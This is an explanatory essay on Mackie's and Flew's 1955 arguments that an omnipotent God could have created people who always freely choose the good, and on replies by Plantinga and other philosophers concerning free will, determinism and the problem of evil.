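# Mackie's argument that God could have made people who always freely do right

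## The problem of evil and the appeal to free will

The problem of evil is the difficulty of reconciling belief in an all-powerful and wholly good God with the existence of evil. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* distinguishes two main forms. The evidential problem is the argument that the evil in the world makes it unlikely that such a God exists. The logical problem is the stronger claim that it is contradictory to believe that both God and evil exist. Many religious thinkers answer by appealing to free will. They say that humans are to blame for the wrong they do, and that God allows it because he wanted people who choose for themselves and may therefore choose badly.

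In 1955 two philosophers raised similar objections to the appeal to free will. J. L. Mackie asked why God could not have made people who always freely choose the good. Antony Flew argued that a choice can be fully caused and still be free, so God could have arranged the causes to make everyone freely do right. Flew's *Divine Omnipotence and Human Freedom* (1954) appeared first, as a short article in the *Hibbert Journal*. Flew dated the issue January 1955, though catalogues also list it under 1954. A much longer version followed in *New Essays in Philosophical Theology* (1955), which Flew edited with Alasdair MacIntyre. Mackie's *Evil and Omnipotence* (1955) appeared in the April issue of *Mind*. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga, whose reply became the most famous, answered both papers in *God and Other Minds* (1967) and took the name "free will defence" from a suggestion of Flew's.

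### Mackie's contradiction

Mackie begins from three propositions, all of them essential, he thinks, to most theological positions:

- God is omnipotent.
- God is wholly good.
- Evil exists.

The claims that God is omnipotent, that God is wholly good, and that evil exists do not explicitly contradict one another. But a set of statements is also inconsistent if one can deduce a contradiction from it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Problem of Evil* explains. Mackie makes the deduction possible by adding two principles: good is opposed to evil, so that a good thing always removes evil as far as it can, and there are no limits to what an omnipotent thing can do. A good and omnipotent God would therefore remove all evil, so if God exists, there is no evil, which contradicts the claim that evil exists.

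This charge is so strong that, if it is mistaken, it is easy to rebut. A critic of Mackie has only to show that the three propositions could all be true, however improbable that is. "Could" here means logical possibility, the absence of contradiction. Rain in London every day for a century is logically possible, though it will never happen, whereas a day on which it both rains and does not rain is logically impossible.

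Mackie is arguing against theists who want to keep all three propositions, and he grants that anyone can escape the problem by giving one up. Rabbi Harold Kushner, in *When Bad Things Happen to Good People* (1981), gave up omnipotence and held that God feels our suffering but cannot stop it. Others have called evil an illusion, though they may then have to admit that the illusion is itself an evil.

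For most of his paper, Mackie concedes the common theist view that omnipotence does not include the power to do what is logically impossible, since theism loses nothing essential by it. An omnipotent being in this sense can do anything that involves no contradiction. *Logical Arguments from Evil and Free Will Defences* gives two examples of what such a being cannot do, which are to make 4 and 5 add up to 17 and to make Vin taller than Fred while Fred is taller than Vin. Some theists have held instead that God laid down the laws of logic as he pleased. They cannot then excuse him by pointing to something that logic forbids, as the appeal to free will does.

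The principle about goodness is harder to defend. A good being wants to promote good as well as remove evil, and when these aims conflict it will look for the best balance, which may include some evil. *Logical Arguments from Evil and Free Will Defences* concludes that theists can reasonably reject both principles, and that Mackie's official argument therefore fails. That seems fair to the argument on his first two pages, but less fair to the rest of his paper, where he asks whether an omnipotent God had to allow evil to get each of the goods that theists have offered as the reason for it.

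### Pain, sympathy and cruelty

Philosophers call a good reason for allowing an evil a "morally sufficient reason". The *Logical Problem of Evil* entry gives the example of Mrs Jones, who let someone inflict pain on her infant daughter because the child needed a polio injection. Mrs Jones had to accept the pain because of how bodies and vaccines work. An omnipotent God could have given the child immunity without the injection, since, as David Lewis (1993) pointed out, he can attach any effect to any cause and never has to allow evil as a means. A good can therefore excuse God for allowing an evil only if having the good without the evil would be a contradiction.

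Mackie sorts goods and evils into orders. Pain and misery are first-order evils, and pleasure and happiness are first-order goods. A second-order good logically requires some first-order evil as a component. If a man breaks his leg and a neighbour sits up with him through the night, the man's pain is a first-order evil and the neighbour's sympathy is a second-order good, since sympathy with his pain is impossible unless he is in pain. If sympathy and heroism matter more than the suffering they involve, a good God might allow the suffering for their sake. Mackie calls this a particularly subtle attempt at a solution. He notes that it makes God less benevolent than believers may like, since God is then not trying to reduce pain, but he does not rest his case on that.

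Suppose that one neighbour shows sympathy to a man with a broken leg, and a second knocks the leg for his own amusement. Cruelty contrasts with sympathy as pain contrasts with happiness, and Mackie counts it as a second-order evil, along with malevolence, callousness and cowardice. If God cares above all about second-order goods, then by the same reasoning he should care above all about removing second-order evils. Yet there is plenty of cruelty in the world, and Mackie adds that theists usually emphasise it more than pain. The value of sympathy may explain the pain in the leg, but it cannot explain the second neighbour's cruelty, because the first could have shown all his sympathy without it. A theist might look for a third-order good that requires cruelty, such as the growth of benevolence in proportion to it, but then there will be third-order evils to explain as well, and so on without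 end.

The appeal to free will has to explain cruelty and other wrongdoing, usually called moral evil, which is evil that consists in or results from the wrong choices of free agents. Natural evil, such as disease or an earthquake, comes from natural processes for which no human being is responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Providence* counts even a failed murder attempt that hurts nobody as a moral evil, because the willing is wrong in itself. It also counts much poverty and disease as moral evils, because greed or neglect lies behind them. Some natural evil remains even on this broad definition of moral evil, and most versions of the free will defence leave it to other arguments.

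### The free will solution

Mackie calls the appeal to free will perhaps the most important of the proposed solutions. In the form he considers, theists try to justify pain but not cruelty, which they ascribe to human beings acting independently of God, so that God is not responsible for it. A theist must then explain why a good God would give people this independence when it would lead to so much evil. The explanation is that free people who sometimes err are better, on the whole, than "innocent automata" whose right actions are wholly determined. Freedom thus becomes a third-order good, worth more than sympathy and heroism would be if God had simply produced them in us.

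Plantinga would say that people who were unable to do wrong would deserve no praise, just as a robot deserves none for dropping an empty can into the recycling bin when its programming left it no alternative. The *Divine Providence* entry gives two more reasons to value freedom. Free creatures choose the principles they live by, and in this they resemble God. God also wants people to love him of their own accord, as anyone would rather have affection given freely than by force.

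Mackie says that theists who argue this way also assume that freedom logically requires cruelty, just as sympathy requires pain. Most defenders of free will would make the weaker claim that free creatures can do wrong but need not, and that God took this risk in making them. This claim is easier to believe, but it leaves open whether the risk ever had to result in wrongdoing.

Speaks's teaching notes *Mackie on the problem of evil* (2005) separate two claims in the free will solution. The first is that free will is so great a good that lacking it would be worse than having the evils that come with it. The second is that not even God can create a being with free will and ensure that it never brings about evil. To ensure a result is to bring it about in a way that leaves no possibility of failure, which is more than hoping for it or foreseeing it. The solution needs both claims. If freedom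 were not worth the evils that come with it, God should have made automata instead. If he could have made free people and ensured that they never did wrong, he should have done that, and the value of freedom would not excuse any cruelty. Mackie and Flew attack the second claim, which is central to the free will defence.

### Defence and theodicy

A reply to Mackie may be either a theodicy or a defence. A theodicy gives God's actual reason for allowing evil, or at least a plausible account of it. A defence gives a reason that God might possibly have, solely to show that there is no contradiction between God and evil. Adams (1985), in *Plantinga on the Problem of Evil*, quotes Plantinga's description of a defence as giving "at most what God's reason might possibly be".

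Plantinga's treatment of natural evil shows the difference between a theodicy and a defence. He considers the possibility that Satan and his cohorts cause every earthquake and disease. This story fails as a theodicy, which has to fit common sense and accepted science, but it may work as a defence because it contains no contradiction. If it were true, natural evil would be moral evil, committed by free beings who are not human. Mackie wrote before Plantinga drew this distinction, and the solution he describes is closer to a theodicy because it offers the value of freedom as God's actual reason for allowing evil.

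*Logical Arguments from Evil and Free Will Defences* objects to settling for a bare defence. A believer may be convinced that a good being always removes evil as far as it can. If she hears an outlandish story in which that principle is false, she still accepts the principle, believes in God and sees that there is evil, so her beliefs clash as before. She needs a reason to give the principle up, and a story she finds less credible than the principle does not give her one. This seems right about what she may reasonably believe. A defence is still useful, though, against a critic who maintains that the principle is a necessary truth, since a single consistent story in which it fails is enough to refute him.

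### Determinism and freedom

Whether God could ensure that free people do right depends on what freedom is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives the example of a person, here called Anna, who is deciding how to spend the evening. She would like to read and would also like to watch a film, and she chooses to read.

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including our choices. If determinism is true and Anna reads tonight, the laws and the state of the world long before her birth had already settled that she would. We tend to picture a choice as a fork in a path, with more than one way forward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) uses this picture to show why determinism looks like a threat to free will. Given the past and the laws, Anna has only one path ahead of her.

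Compatibilism is the view that Anna's choice can be free even if it was determined. For older compatibilists such as Hobbes, a person is free when she does what she wants and nothing stands in her way. Nobody forced the book on Anna or hid the film. These philosophers say she could have watched the film, in the sense that she would have watched it if she had chosen to. Their critics ask whether she could have *chosen* it. It does not help to reply that she would have chosen the film if she had wanted to, because she did want to and still chose the book. Later compatibilists have looked for better accounts, and some deny that freedom requires the ability to do otherwise.

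Libertarian freedom, which is unrelated to the political doctrine, is more demanding. It requires that nothing outside Anna's control determine her choice. She must have been able to choose the film even given exactly the same history of the world up to the moment of decision, including her own beliefs and desires. Her love of the book may incline her towards reading, but it cannot guarantee that she will.

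Those who offer the free will defence mean freedom in this libertarian sense. If God made it certain that Anna would read, then something outside her control determined her choice, and by the libertarian standard she did not choose freely. Giving her such freedom while ensuring how she uses it would be a contradiction, and Mackie agreed that omnipotence does not include the power to bring about contradictions. Compatibilists see no contradiction, since God might determine the choice through Anna's own wants and leave it free. Even libertarians could dispute the defence's picture of God's will as acting on Anna from outside, as a natural cause would. The *Divine Providence* entry calls that picture "at best unlikely".

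## The person who freely does right once, and so could do so always

Mackie attacks the free will solution by starting from a point his opponents accept, that people sometimes freely do right, and asking why they could not always do so.

His argument fills a single paragraph and has four steps:

1. It is logically possible for a person freely to choose the good on one occasion, or on several.
2. So it is logically possible for a person freely to choose the good on every occasion.
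3. So an omnipotent God could have made people who always freely choose the good.
4. A wholly good God who could have made such people would have done so.

Mackie thinks God could have made people who act freely and always go right, an option he calls "obviously better". He thinks theists overlooked it when they wrote as if God had to choose between innocent automata and free people who sometimes err. Since people do go wrong, Mackie concludes that no omnipotent and wholly good God made them.

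Theists can hardly reject the starting point, since they value freedom partly because people can use it to do right. The last step also looks strong, because people who always freely did right would have the freedom that theists value, and nobody would suffer cruelty at their hands. Pruss (2002), in *A New Free Will Defense*, summarises this step as saying that God would be morally obliged to create a world of such people. Most of the dispute has been about the third step, but the second also needs more support than Mackie gave it.

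### From one occasion to every occasion

Mackie moves from the possibility of freely doing right "on one, or on several, occasions" to the possibility of doing so "on every occasion". This inference is invalid if it rests only on its general form, because two things can each be possible without being possible together. In a lottery with a thousand ticket holders and one prize, for example, each person could win, but they could not all win. The inference therefore needs some further fact about free choices.

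Free right choices do not seem to exclude one another the way one person's win in the lottery excludes everyone else's. If Charles, a county commissioner, leaves the county's money alone on Monday, he can leave it alone on Tuesday too. Mackie needs the premise that however many times a person has freely chosen right, it is still possible for the next free choice to be right. The weaker premise that any two right choices can go together is not enough, since any two of three friends can ride in a two-seat car but all three cannot. With the stronger premise, one right choice can be followed by another, and so on to the end of a human life, which contains a finite number of choices.

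Libertarians should accept this premise, because they hold that a free choice could always have gone the other way. Suppose Charles has made nine free choices, all right, and now faces a tenth. If the first nine made it impossible for him to choose rightly again, he would have to choose wrongly, and his choice would not be free. So if the tenth choice is free, he can choose rightly, and ten free right choices in a row are possible.

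A few cases look like exceptions. A man who has promised to be in two places at noon will break a promise whatever he does. But he need not have made both promises, and if the clash was not his fault, it is hard to say that he chooses wrongly when he keeps the more important one. Some right acts also presuppose wrong ones. Nobody can apologise for an insult without having given it, so a faultless life cannot include that apology. But Mackie needs only a right act on each occasion that the person actually meets, not a life that includes every kind of right act.

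Habit raises a subtler difficulty. Years of honesty might make Charles unable to steal, and a strict libertarian could then say that he no longer freely leaves the money alone. On that view, a long run of right choices might end the freedom that gave those choices their value. Plantinga, in *The Free Will Defence*, an early version of his reply to Mackie, counts an action as free if it is not causally determined, or if an earlier undetermined action by the same person is among its causes. Charles's settled honesty would then count as free, because he built it up by choices that could have gone the other way. Mackie's argument also doesn't require habits to become this fixed, since Charles might remain able to steal all his life and never do it.

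### Could one right act be the only act?

If God could have made a world containing only one free action, and that a right one, everyone in that world would always freely do right, and Mackie would not have to argue from once to always. In his lecture notes *Mackie's Critique of the Free Will Defense*, Koons concludes that such a world is probably impossible. His example is a commissioner named Charles who freely declines a bribe. Charles could not do this in a world without money or county commissions, which take a good deal of society and history to produce. Koons suggests that any world with that much history may include some wrong actions.

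The example may even favour Koons more than he claims, since nobody can decline a bribe unless somebody offers one, and offering a bribe is usually wrong. But not every right act depends on someone else's wrongdoing. If a clerk overpaid Charles by an honest mistake and Charles returned the money, his act would still require money, a payroll and a long history behind them, but it would not require that anyone in that history did wrong.

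Koons is right that we cannot take a good act out of its context and build a world from it alone. It is harder to believe that the context must include wrongdoing, at least if people have libertarian freedom. In any history of free people that includes wrongdoing, the person who made the first wrong choice made it freely, and so could have chosen right. Later events would then have been different, and other people might have been born and faced other temptations. But they too would have chosen freely, so each of them could have chosen right. Following the right choice at every point leads to a history in which nobody ever does wrong.

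Compatibilists cannot use this argument, because on their view a free choice may have only one possible outcome given the past. Koons says that we do not know enough about the causal processes compatibilists count as free to be sure that a rich world could contain many of them without many leading to wrong actions. His demand for proof is fair, since Mackie claims to have found a contradiction and must establish whatever he relies on. A compatibilist would reply that God chooses the laws and the starting conditions. Flew takes up this reply in his version of the argument.

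Similarly, even if each person could always freely do right, it does not follow that everyone could do so together. Plantinga calls a set of possible people "co-possible" when all of them could exist together, and he warns that this does not follow from each of them being able to exist. If a woman's parents met only because one of them robbed the other, she might not exist in a world without theft. A world in which everyone always freely did right might therefore contain none of us. That could trouble someone who thinks God particularly wanted to create us, but it does not damage the argument as Mackie states it, since he needs only some group of free people who could all be faultless together.

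### Ten choices

Suppose Charles has ten chances to take the county's money. Each time there is a 90% chance that he will leave it alone, and none of his choices affects the others. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories, and he does right every time in only one of them.

The chance of the faultless history is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. It is the most likely single history, and any particular history with one theft and nine right choices has a chance of about 0.04. But Charles will probably steal at least once, because so many of the possible histories include a theft. If he has 100 chances to steal instead of ten, the probability of a faultless record falls to about one in 38,000.

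Even then the faultless history is logically possible, and Charles is as free in it as in the others. At each of the hundred choices he could take the money, and each time he does not. If God made Charles and left him alone, this history might come about, but God would have hoped for it without ensuring it. He could make 38,000 people like Charles and expect about one of them to be faultless, but he could not tell from the odds which one.

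A better character would improve the odds. If Charles had a 99.9% chance of leaving the money alone each time, he would have about a 90% chance of getting through a hundred choices without stealing. Still, as long as any chance of theft remains, nobody has ensured that he will be faultless. Some libertarians would object to assigning probabilities to free choices at all, but the distinction between a possible outcome and an ensured one depends only on both options being open to Charles each time.

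### Possible, created and ensured

The example separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- **The possibility claim:** it is logically possible for a free person to live a faultless life.
- **The creation claim:** God could create someone who would live such a life, leaving every choice to that person.
- **The ensuring claim:** God could ensure that a free person lives such a life.

Mackie's critics generally grant the possibility claim. Plantinga writes that it is "granted by everyone" that a person who is free to do wrong might never do it, and he says that a defender of free will would concede that all free people could always do right. He objects instead to Mackie's further principle that an omnipotent God can create any logically possible state of affairs. It is logically possible that there are people whom God did not create, but God cannot create people whom he did not create.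 So there are logically possible states of affairs that God cannot bring about.

Mackie says God could have made people "such that they always freely choose the good", which may refer to the creation claim or to the ensuring claim. Steuer (1974), in *Once More on the Free Will Defence*, distinguishes two readings of the phrase. God might construct people so that they always choose the good, as a craftsman builds a clock to keep good time. Or he might create only people who he knows will always choose the good, as an employer might hire only applicants she knows to be honest. The employer does not make anyone honest by hiring them.

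In his last book, *The Miracle of Theism*, Mackie moved towards the employer's position. Rodríguez (2021), in *Aquinas on Evil and the Will*, quotes him as agreeing that it would be incoherent to say that God "makes men freely choose the good", since forcing people to choose one way would take away their freedom. Mackie added that God might still have created beings who would always freely choose the good, which leaves God able to decide whom to create. Rodríguez nevertheless reads the later argument as compatibilist, with God supplying the inner conditions that lead people always to want the good.

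Mackie needs more than the possibility claim. All of Charles's 1,024 histories are possible, but this does not show that God could have brought about whichever one he liked. The ensuring claim would give Mackie what he needs, and he can defend it if compatibilism is true. Cohen (2025) rejects compatibilism, but says in *The opposition of omnibenevolence towards evil* that if it were true, God could prevent all moral evil by causing every obligatory free action. Cohen thinks that Mackie's argument fails because it relies on compatibilism, and he looks for other versions that do not.

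The creation claim would also be enough for Mackie if God knows what each person he might create would freely do. God could then choose to create people who would never go wrong and leave them to make their own choices. This version requires that there are truths about what possible people would freely do, which philosophers call counterfactuals of freedom, and that at least one possible person would be faultless. It does not require compatibilism. Plantinga's best-known reply is that perhaps everyone God could create would go wrong at least once if left free.

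Boone, in *Must God Create the Best Available Creatures?*, objects instead to Mackie's last step. Suppose God could create either a person who would freely return the clerk's overpayment or one who would freely keep it. Mackie assumes that a good God must create the first. Boone argues that if this is so, and even one possible person would choose right, then God could never allow anyone to choose wrong. Created people would then have no genuine freedom, because they could never do wrong.

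The comparison with the employer does not fully answer Boone. An employer who hires only honest people might have made a mistake and hired a thief, but on Mackie's assumption a perfect God could not make that mistake. A better answer is that God's choice depends on what the person would do, so his choice is not why she does right. If she would have kept the money, he would not have created her. This seems to leave the act up to her, although it is odd to say she could have kept the money if she would not have existed in any world where she was going to keep it. A libertarian who finds this too odd has a reason to doubt the last step of Mackie's argument even after granting the others.

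### Farrell and Grave

P. M. Farrell, a Dominican, replied to Mackie in *Mind* in 1958 and appears to have rejected the possibility claim itself. *Aristotle and Corruptibility* (Williams, 1965) describes the reply as a brief account of the doctrine of evil held by followers of Thomas Aquinas, on which evil is the lack of something that ought to be present, as blindness is the lack of sight in an eye. Farrell argued that a universe containing both corruptible and incorruptible goods is better than one containing only incorruptible goods. If creatures are to show the corruptible kind, he wrote, "they must be corruptible and they must sometimes corrupt". A God who wanted the better universe would then have to accept some failures.

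Mackie (1962), in *Theism and Utopia*, answered that the conclusion does not follow. The argument shows that a creature must be able to fail. To conclude that creatures sometimes do fail, Farrell must also assume that whatever is able to fail will at some time fail. Williams too found Farrell's sentence paradoxical at first sight and did not think its final words self-evident. He then discussed a chapter in *On the Heavens* where Aristotle argues that a thing able to perish cannot last for ever. Even if Aristotle was right, Farrell would still need to show that people must fail within their short lives, since a glass that can break may still be whole after seventy years.

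Over a long enough time, failures become overwhelmingly likely but not logically necessary. Their likelihood may make Farrell's assumption look plausible. A person with a 10% chance of stealing on each of a hundred occasions has a better than 99.99% chance of stealing at least once, but it is still possible that they never steal. In an endless series of such choices, the chance of a faultless record would be exactly zero, but such a record would still not be a contradiction. Every other particular endless sequence of choices would also have a chance of zero, and one of the sequences would have to happen.

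Rodríguez, in the same tradition, argues more carefully that only God's will is by nature directed to the perfect good, so a created will that could not even want evil would be indistinguishable from God's. Since God's will is uncreated, he could not create one like it without contradiction. If this is right, God could not have made people who are unable to want to do wrong. But the argument does not rule out people who can want to do wrong and always decide against it, so it does not count against the possibility claim.

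S. A. Grave replied before Farrell, in *Mind* in 1956, and argued differently. Mackie quotes him as saying that moral evils are "not necessary, but necessarily possible, consequences of freedom". The claim that a free person must be able to do wrong is much weaker than the claim that she must do wrong. In the example of the ten choices, Charles is able to steal on every occasion in all 1,024 histories, including the one in which he never does. Grave's statement is therefore consistent with the possibility claim.

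Grave denied that God could make anyone freely choose the good, which is an objection to the ensuring claim. In the passages Mackie quotes, he describes a free choice as one that the same person could have made differently in the same circumstances. He also holds that God could not have made the person choose as he did by "concealed manipulation", either at the moment of choice or when creating him. Mackie complained that Grave did not separate the steps of the argument, and thought that if he had, he would have wanted to reject each of them. Judging from the quotations, Grave's case is strongest against the step about God's power, and his remark that evil is only a possible consequence of freedom counts against any attempt to block the argument at an earlier step. He also still has to answer the employer's case, since choosing a person who would act well does not seem to be manipulation.

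### Choice, character and chance

In 1955 Mackie had already considered a reply like Farrell's, that freedom logically requires some wrong choices. He thought that anyone who said this must be using "freedom" to mean complete randomness, including randomness between good and evil. People's choices would then be free only if their characters did not determine them.

Mackie argued that to clear God of blame, theists must take freedom to mean that nothing in people, as God made them, determines their wrong choices. If people's characters determined those choices, God would have settled them when he gave people their characters, and would be responsible for them. But Mackie objected that undetermined choices would be random. He asked how randomness could be a characteristic of the will, and why it should be the most important good, as the free will solution requires. He also asked what merit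 there could be in an action that the agent's nature did not determine.

If Charles steals because of the greedy character God gave him, God is to blame. If Charles's character has nothing to do with the theft, God may escape blame, but then Charles's freedom is worth no more than the spin of a roulette wheel. Mackie concludes that the free will solution is plausible only to people who confuse two meanings of "freedom". They think of people acting from their own natures when they explain why freedom is valuable, but of sheer randomness when they explain why God is not responsible. Mackie considers this enough to refute the solution, but he also asks why God does not intervene when he sees someone beginning to will wrongly.

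Libertarians reply that Mackie overlooks the possibility that a person's character and reasons incline her towards a choice without making it inevitable. Mintoff, in *God and Freedom*, argues that if this idea of "inclining, without necessitating" is coherent, Mackie's argument is unsound and Plantinga's response is correct. He thinks the objections to his own argument assume, without giving reasons, that the idea is incoherent.

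Charles is fairly honest, so he has a 90% chance of leaving the money alone. If he leaves it, he does so out of honesty, and if he takes it, it is because he wants a new car. Either way, he acts for a reason, and the motive is his own. Unlike a roulette wheel, he has reasons and a character, so it is misleading to call his choice random merely because nothing determined it. Some libertarians add that Charles himself causes his free acts, and that this does not consist in earlier events in his mind causing them. On Plantinga's account, a free choice can even follow inevitably from a person's character, provided that earlier undetermined choices helped form that character.

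This answers Mackie's claim that undetermined choices must be random in the sense of having nothing to do with the agent, but part of the worry behind the claim remains. Imagine two men exactly like Charles, with the same past, the same honesty and the same wish for a car. One takes the money and the other leaves it. Each acted for a reason, but nothing about either man before the choice explains why one acted on his honesty and the other on his wish for a car. A libertarian can say that the two men simply chose differently and that no further explanation is needed. Critics will feel that whatever made the difference was luck, and it is hard to praise or blame a man for luck. Going back to the earlier choices that formed his character does not help, because the same question arises about each of them.

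If character can make right choices likely without determining them, God could have given people better characters and still left them libertarian freedom. A person with a 90% chance of choosing rightly each time has almost no chance of making a hundred right choices in a row, but with a 99.9% chance she will probably succeed. A theist who says that inclinations leave freedom intact therefore needs a further reason why God did not make our inclinations towards the good much stronger. Stronger inclinations would not guarantee the world without moral evil that Mackie describes, but their possibility would make the amount of evil in this world harder to excuse.

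Libertarians have not explained why the remaining chance of doing wrong is worth having. Suppose Clara's honesty always leads her to return money that is not hers, while Charles has a 10% chance of keeping it. Most people would rather trust Clara with the county's accounts. If she became honest through choices of her own that could have gone the other way, both Mackie and Plantinga can admire her. If God created her honest, Plantinga would say her right choices were not free, because God had determined them. Mackie would say they were free and valuable because they came from her own nature, and that God could have made everyone like her.

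## The person whose right choices are fully caused

Flew argued that someone like Clara, whose God-given honesty always leads her to return the money, still acts freely, as Mackie's argument requires. He started from how we ordinarily talk about choices and drew conclusions about what God could have done.

### Murdo and Mairi

Gundogdu (2015), in *On Flew's Compatibilism and His Objections to Theistic Libertarianism*, retells Flew's main example. Murdo and Mairi are ordinary young people who get on well and are under no pressure from their families or anyone else. Murdo loves Mairi, asks her to marry him, and they marry. It is natural to say that he married her of his own free will and could have done otherwise. Flew points out that saying this does not mean that the proposal had no causes or that nobody could have predicted it. People who knew the couple may well have known that they would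 marry.

Some of the causes may be physiological. If Murdo's endocrine glands had been in a different condition, he might never have thought of marrying Mairi. Flew accepts that the state of the glands was a cause of the proposal but denies that it was the only one. Murdo's love for Mairi also explains the proposal, and both explanations can be true. Glands do not make decisions, so saying that they decided and Murdo did not is a metaphor. Nor do they coerce him from outside, as an angry father with a shotgun might, because they are part of him.

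Flew used a similar marriage in other papers of the time to answer philosophers who denied that anyone ever acts freely. He argued that we can teach the phrase "of his own free will" by pointing to a man who, under no social pressure, marries the woman he wants to marry. If such cases give the phrase its meaning, nobody could discover that none of them is a case of free will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradigm Case Arguments* identifies two premises in the argument, that such marriages happen and that they are model examples of free action. It points out that an invented example can also explain a word, so our understanding of "free will" does not prove that there are free actions. Flew also needs the premise that people do marry in this way, which hardly anyone disputes.

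Arthur Danto, quoted in Information Philosopher's *The Paradigm-Case Argument*, thought that this kind of appeal to ordinary language was irrelevant to the old problem of free will. If Smith's marriage has failed and he is crying on our shoulder, we might tell him that he married of his own free will. We say this to reproach him, with no theory in mind about what caused his decision.

Danto's objection matters even more when Flew turns to God. Even if Murdo's marriage is a model of free action, it might not be one if the state of the world before his birth had made it inevitable. People who learn the phrase from such marriages can see that nobody forced the couple, but not whether the decision was inevitable. The example therefore cannot show by itself that freedom and determinism are compatible. Flew also needs to explain what we mean by saying that Murdo could have done otherwise.

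### If he had chosen otherwise

In a passage that Plantinga quotes, Flew says that a person could have helped doing something if he could have done otherwise had he chosen to. The alternatives must have been within the capacities of someone with his strength, intelligence and knowledge. Murdo meets this condition, because he would have stayed single if he had chosen to. A man whose legs are paralysed cannot help staying in his chair, since he would stay there whatever he chose.

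This account is consistent with determinism. If determinism is true, the actual past and the laws of nature guaranteed that Murdo would choose marriage. But Flew's condition concerns what would have happened if he had chosen otherwise, and that can have a definite answer even if he was never going to choose otherwise.

The standard objection, which critics raised about Anna and her film, is that a person may be unable to make the other choice. Suppose a man is so terrified of dogs that he cannot choose to stroke one. His arm works, he is intelligent enough, and he knows how to do it, so he would succeed if he chose to. Flew's account therefore implies that he could have stroked the dog, which seems false because he could not choose to.

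A compatibilist can do better by asking whether a person's choices respond to reasons. Murdo would not have proposed if he had learned that Mairi loved someone else. The frightened man would keep away from the dog even if he knew it was harmless and someone offered him a fortune to touch it. This difference remains even if earlier causes settled both choices, so Flew could say that Murdo is free and the frightened man is not. Libertarians will still object that Murdo could not have chosen otherwise given the same past and reasons. Flew can reply that nobody has this ability in mind when they say that Murdo married freely, but libertarians think the ability is part of what makes a person responsible.

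### How God could arrange it

What Flew calls the "keystone argument" of the free will defence is that God could not, without contradiction, arrange the laws of nature so that everyone always freely does right. If an action can be both freely chosen and "fully determined by caused causes", there is no contradiction and the argument fails.

Plantinga spells out what Flew presumably means by a causally determined action. If Murdo's proposal to Mairi is determined, then there is a set S of statements about earlier events, and a set L of laws of nature, such that S alone does not imply that he proposes, but S and L together do. S might include his upbringing, his love for Mairi and the state of his glands.

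God chose both the laws and how the world began, which together fix everything that happens later in a deterministic world. If God wanted Murdo to keep his marriage vows, he could choose laws and a beginning that would make Murdo loving and honest and lead him to keep them for those reasons. Flew speaks only of arranging the laws, but the same laws can produce different lives from different beginnings, so God would have to choose both. Bishop (1993), in *Compatibilism and the Free Will Defence*, describes God's task this way and calls it a tall order, though not beyond omnipotence.

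The requirement is demanding because the laws that make Murdo kind must also make Mairi and everyone else kind, whatever circumstances they meet. Koons's doubt about determined worlds applies here, since perhaps any beginning that led to billions of people under laws as simple as ours would also lead to some thieves. But an omnipotent God could have used more complicated laws, even a separate law for each person. A theist might reply that simple laws are valuable in themselves, but then the value of simplicity, rather than the value of freedom, would have to justify the theft.

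In his paragraph, Mackie says that God could have made people who always freely choose the good, but he doesn't say how. Flew describes how God could ensure it, but if compatibilism is false, the causes that guarantee Murdo's right choices also make them unfree, and Flew's argument fails. Mackie's may survive, because the claim that God could have created people who would never go wrong does not depend on compatibilism. Plantinga called the two objections "closely allied", but he thought Mackie's was more serious and that he could deal with Flew's fairly quickly.

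### Unfettered actions

Plantinga thinks it paradoxical to say that a man acts freely if all his actions are causally determined, and suspects that Flew is the one using "free" in an unusual way. He does not try to prove this, but he notes that defenders of free will think "Not all free actions are causally determined" is a necessary truth, while Flew denies it, which suggests that they mean different things by "free". So Plantinga offers to "make Flew a present of the word" and restate the defence without it.

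Plantinga calls an action "unfettered" if it is free in Flew's sense and also causally undetermined. If causes settled Murdo's proposal, it may have been free in Flew's sense, but it was not unfettered. The restated defence holds that a world where people perform both good and evil unfettered actions is better than one where they perform only good actions, all of them fettered. God cannot determine an undetermined action, so he cannot ensure that people's unfettered actions are always right. Plantinga concludes that Flew's objection is "merely verbal" and does not damage the defence.

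This answers Flew's claim about contradiction. But the free will solution also works only if freedom is worth the evils that come with it, and Plantinga's new word makes that harder to believe. Nearly everyone would agree that it is better for Murdo to marry Mairi freely than under threat. It is much less obvious that his marriage is better if his love and his reasons left some chance that he would not propose.

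The word "unfettered" makes the restated defence sound more attractive than it is, because we naturally think people are better off without fetters. But on Plantinga's definition, a man who does exactly what he wants for good reasons, with nobody in his way, is fettered if earlier causes settled what he would do. If we call actions "determined" or "undetermined" instead, Plantinga has to say why undetermined kindness together with undetermined cruelty is better than determined kindness alone.

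Plantinga might answer that a defence needs only a possible reason for allowing evil, so it is enough that undetermined action might be worth more. But basic comparisons of value do not seem to vary from one possible world to another. If undetermined honesty is better than causally determined honesty in any possible world, it is presumably better in all of them, including ours. So if Plantinga claims that undetermined action might be worth more, he is committed to claiming that it is, and he needs a reason to think so.

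In 1973 Flew argued that a free will defence must rely on either compatibilist or libertarian freedom. If it relies on compatibilist freedom, God could have made free people who never choose evil. Flew also rejected the libertarian option because he thought, in Gundogdu's summary, that nobody can consistently defend both libertarian free will and the God of classical theism. Aquinas, for example, taught that God is at work as a cause in everything that acts, including the human will.

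Gundogdu notes that philosophers of religion, including Purtill in 1977, have paid more attention to this second claim than to Flew's case for compatibilism. He thinks the second claim depends on the first. That does not seem right, because if God causes every choice, people lack libertarian freedom, whether or not they have freedom of some other kind. A different weakness of Flew's claim is that theists need not accept Aquinas's view of divine causation. They can say that God gives people the power to choose and keeps them in existence without causing them to choose one thing over another. Flew's dilemma is therefore a serious problem for Aquinas's followers, but much less of one for Plantinga.

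### Why undetermined goodness might be worth more

A. A. Howsepian has tried to show that people with libertarian freedom can become better than people whose choices are determined. According to Cowan's *Let's Play GOLF!* (2021), Howsepian values libertarian freedom as a means of acquiring virtue, not as something valuable in itself.

Howsepian says that a person can do good either by performing a good action or by refraining from an evil one. To refrain from stealing, a person must intend not to steal. Howsepian holds that nobody can intend to do something she knows is impossible, and infers that nobody can refrain from something she knows she could not have done. He then imagines two worlds where nobody does wrong. People in the first have libertarian freedom, people in the second have only compatibilist freedom, and all of them know which kind they have. When tempted to steal, people in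 the first world refrain, while people in the second only appear to. He concludes that the first world contains more good actions and better people.

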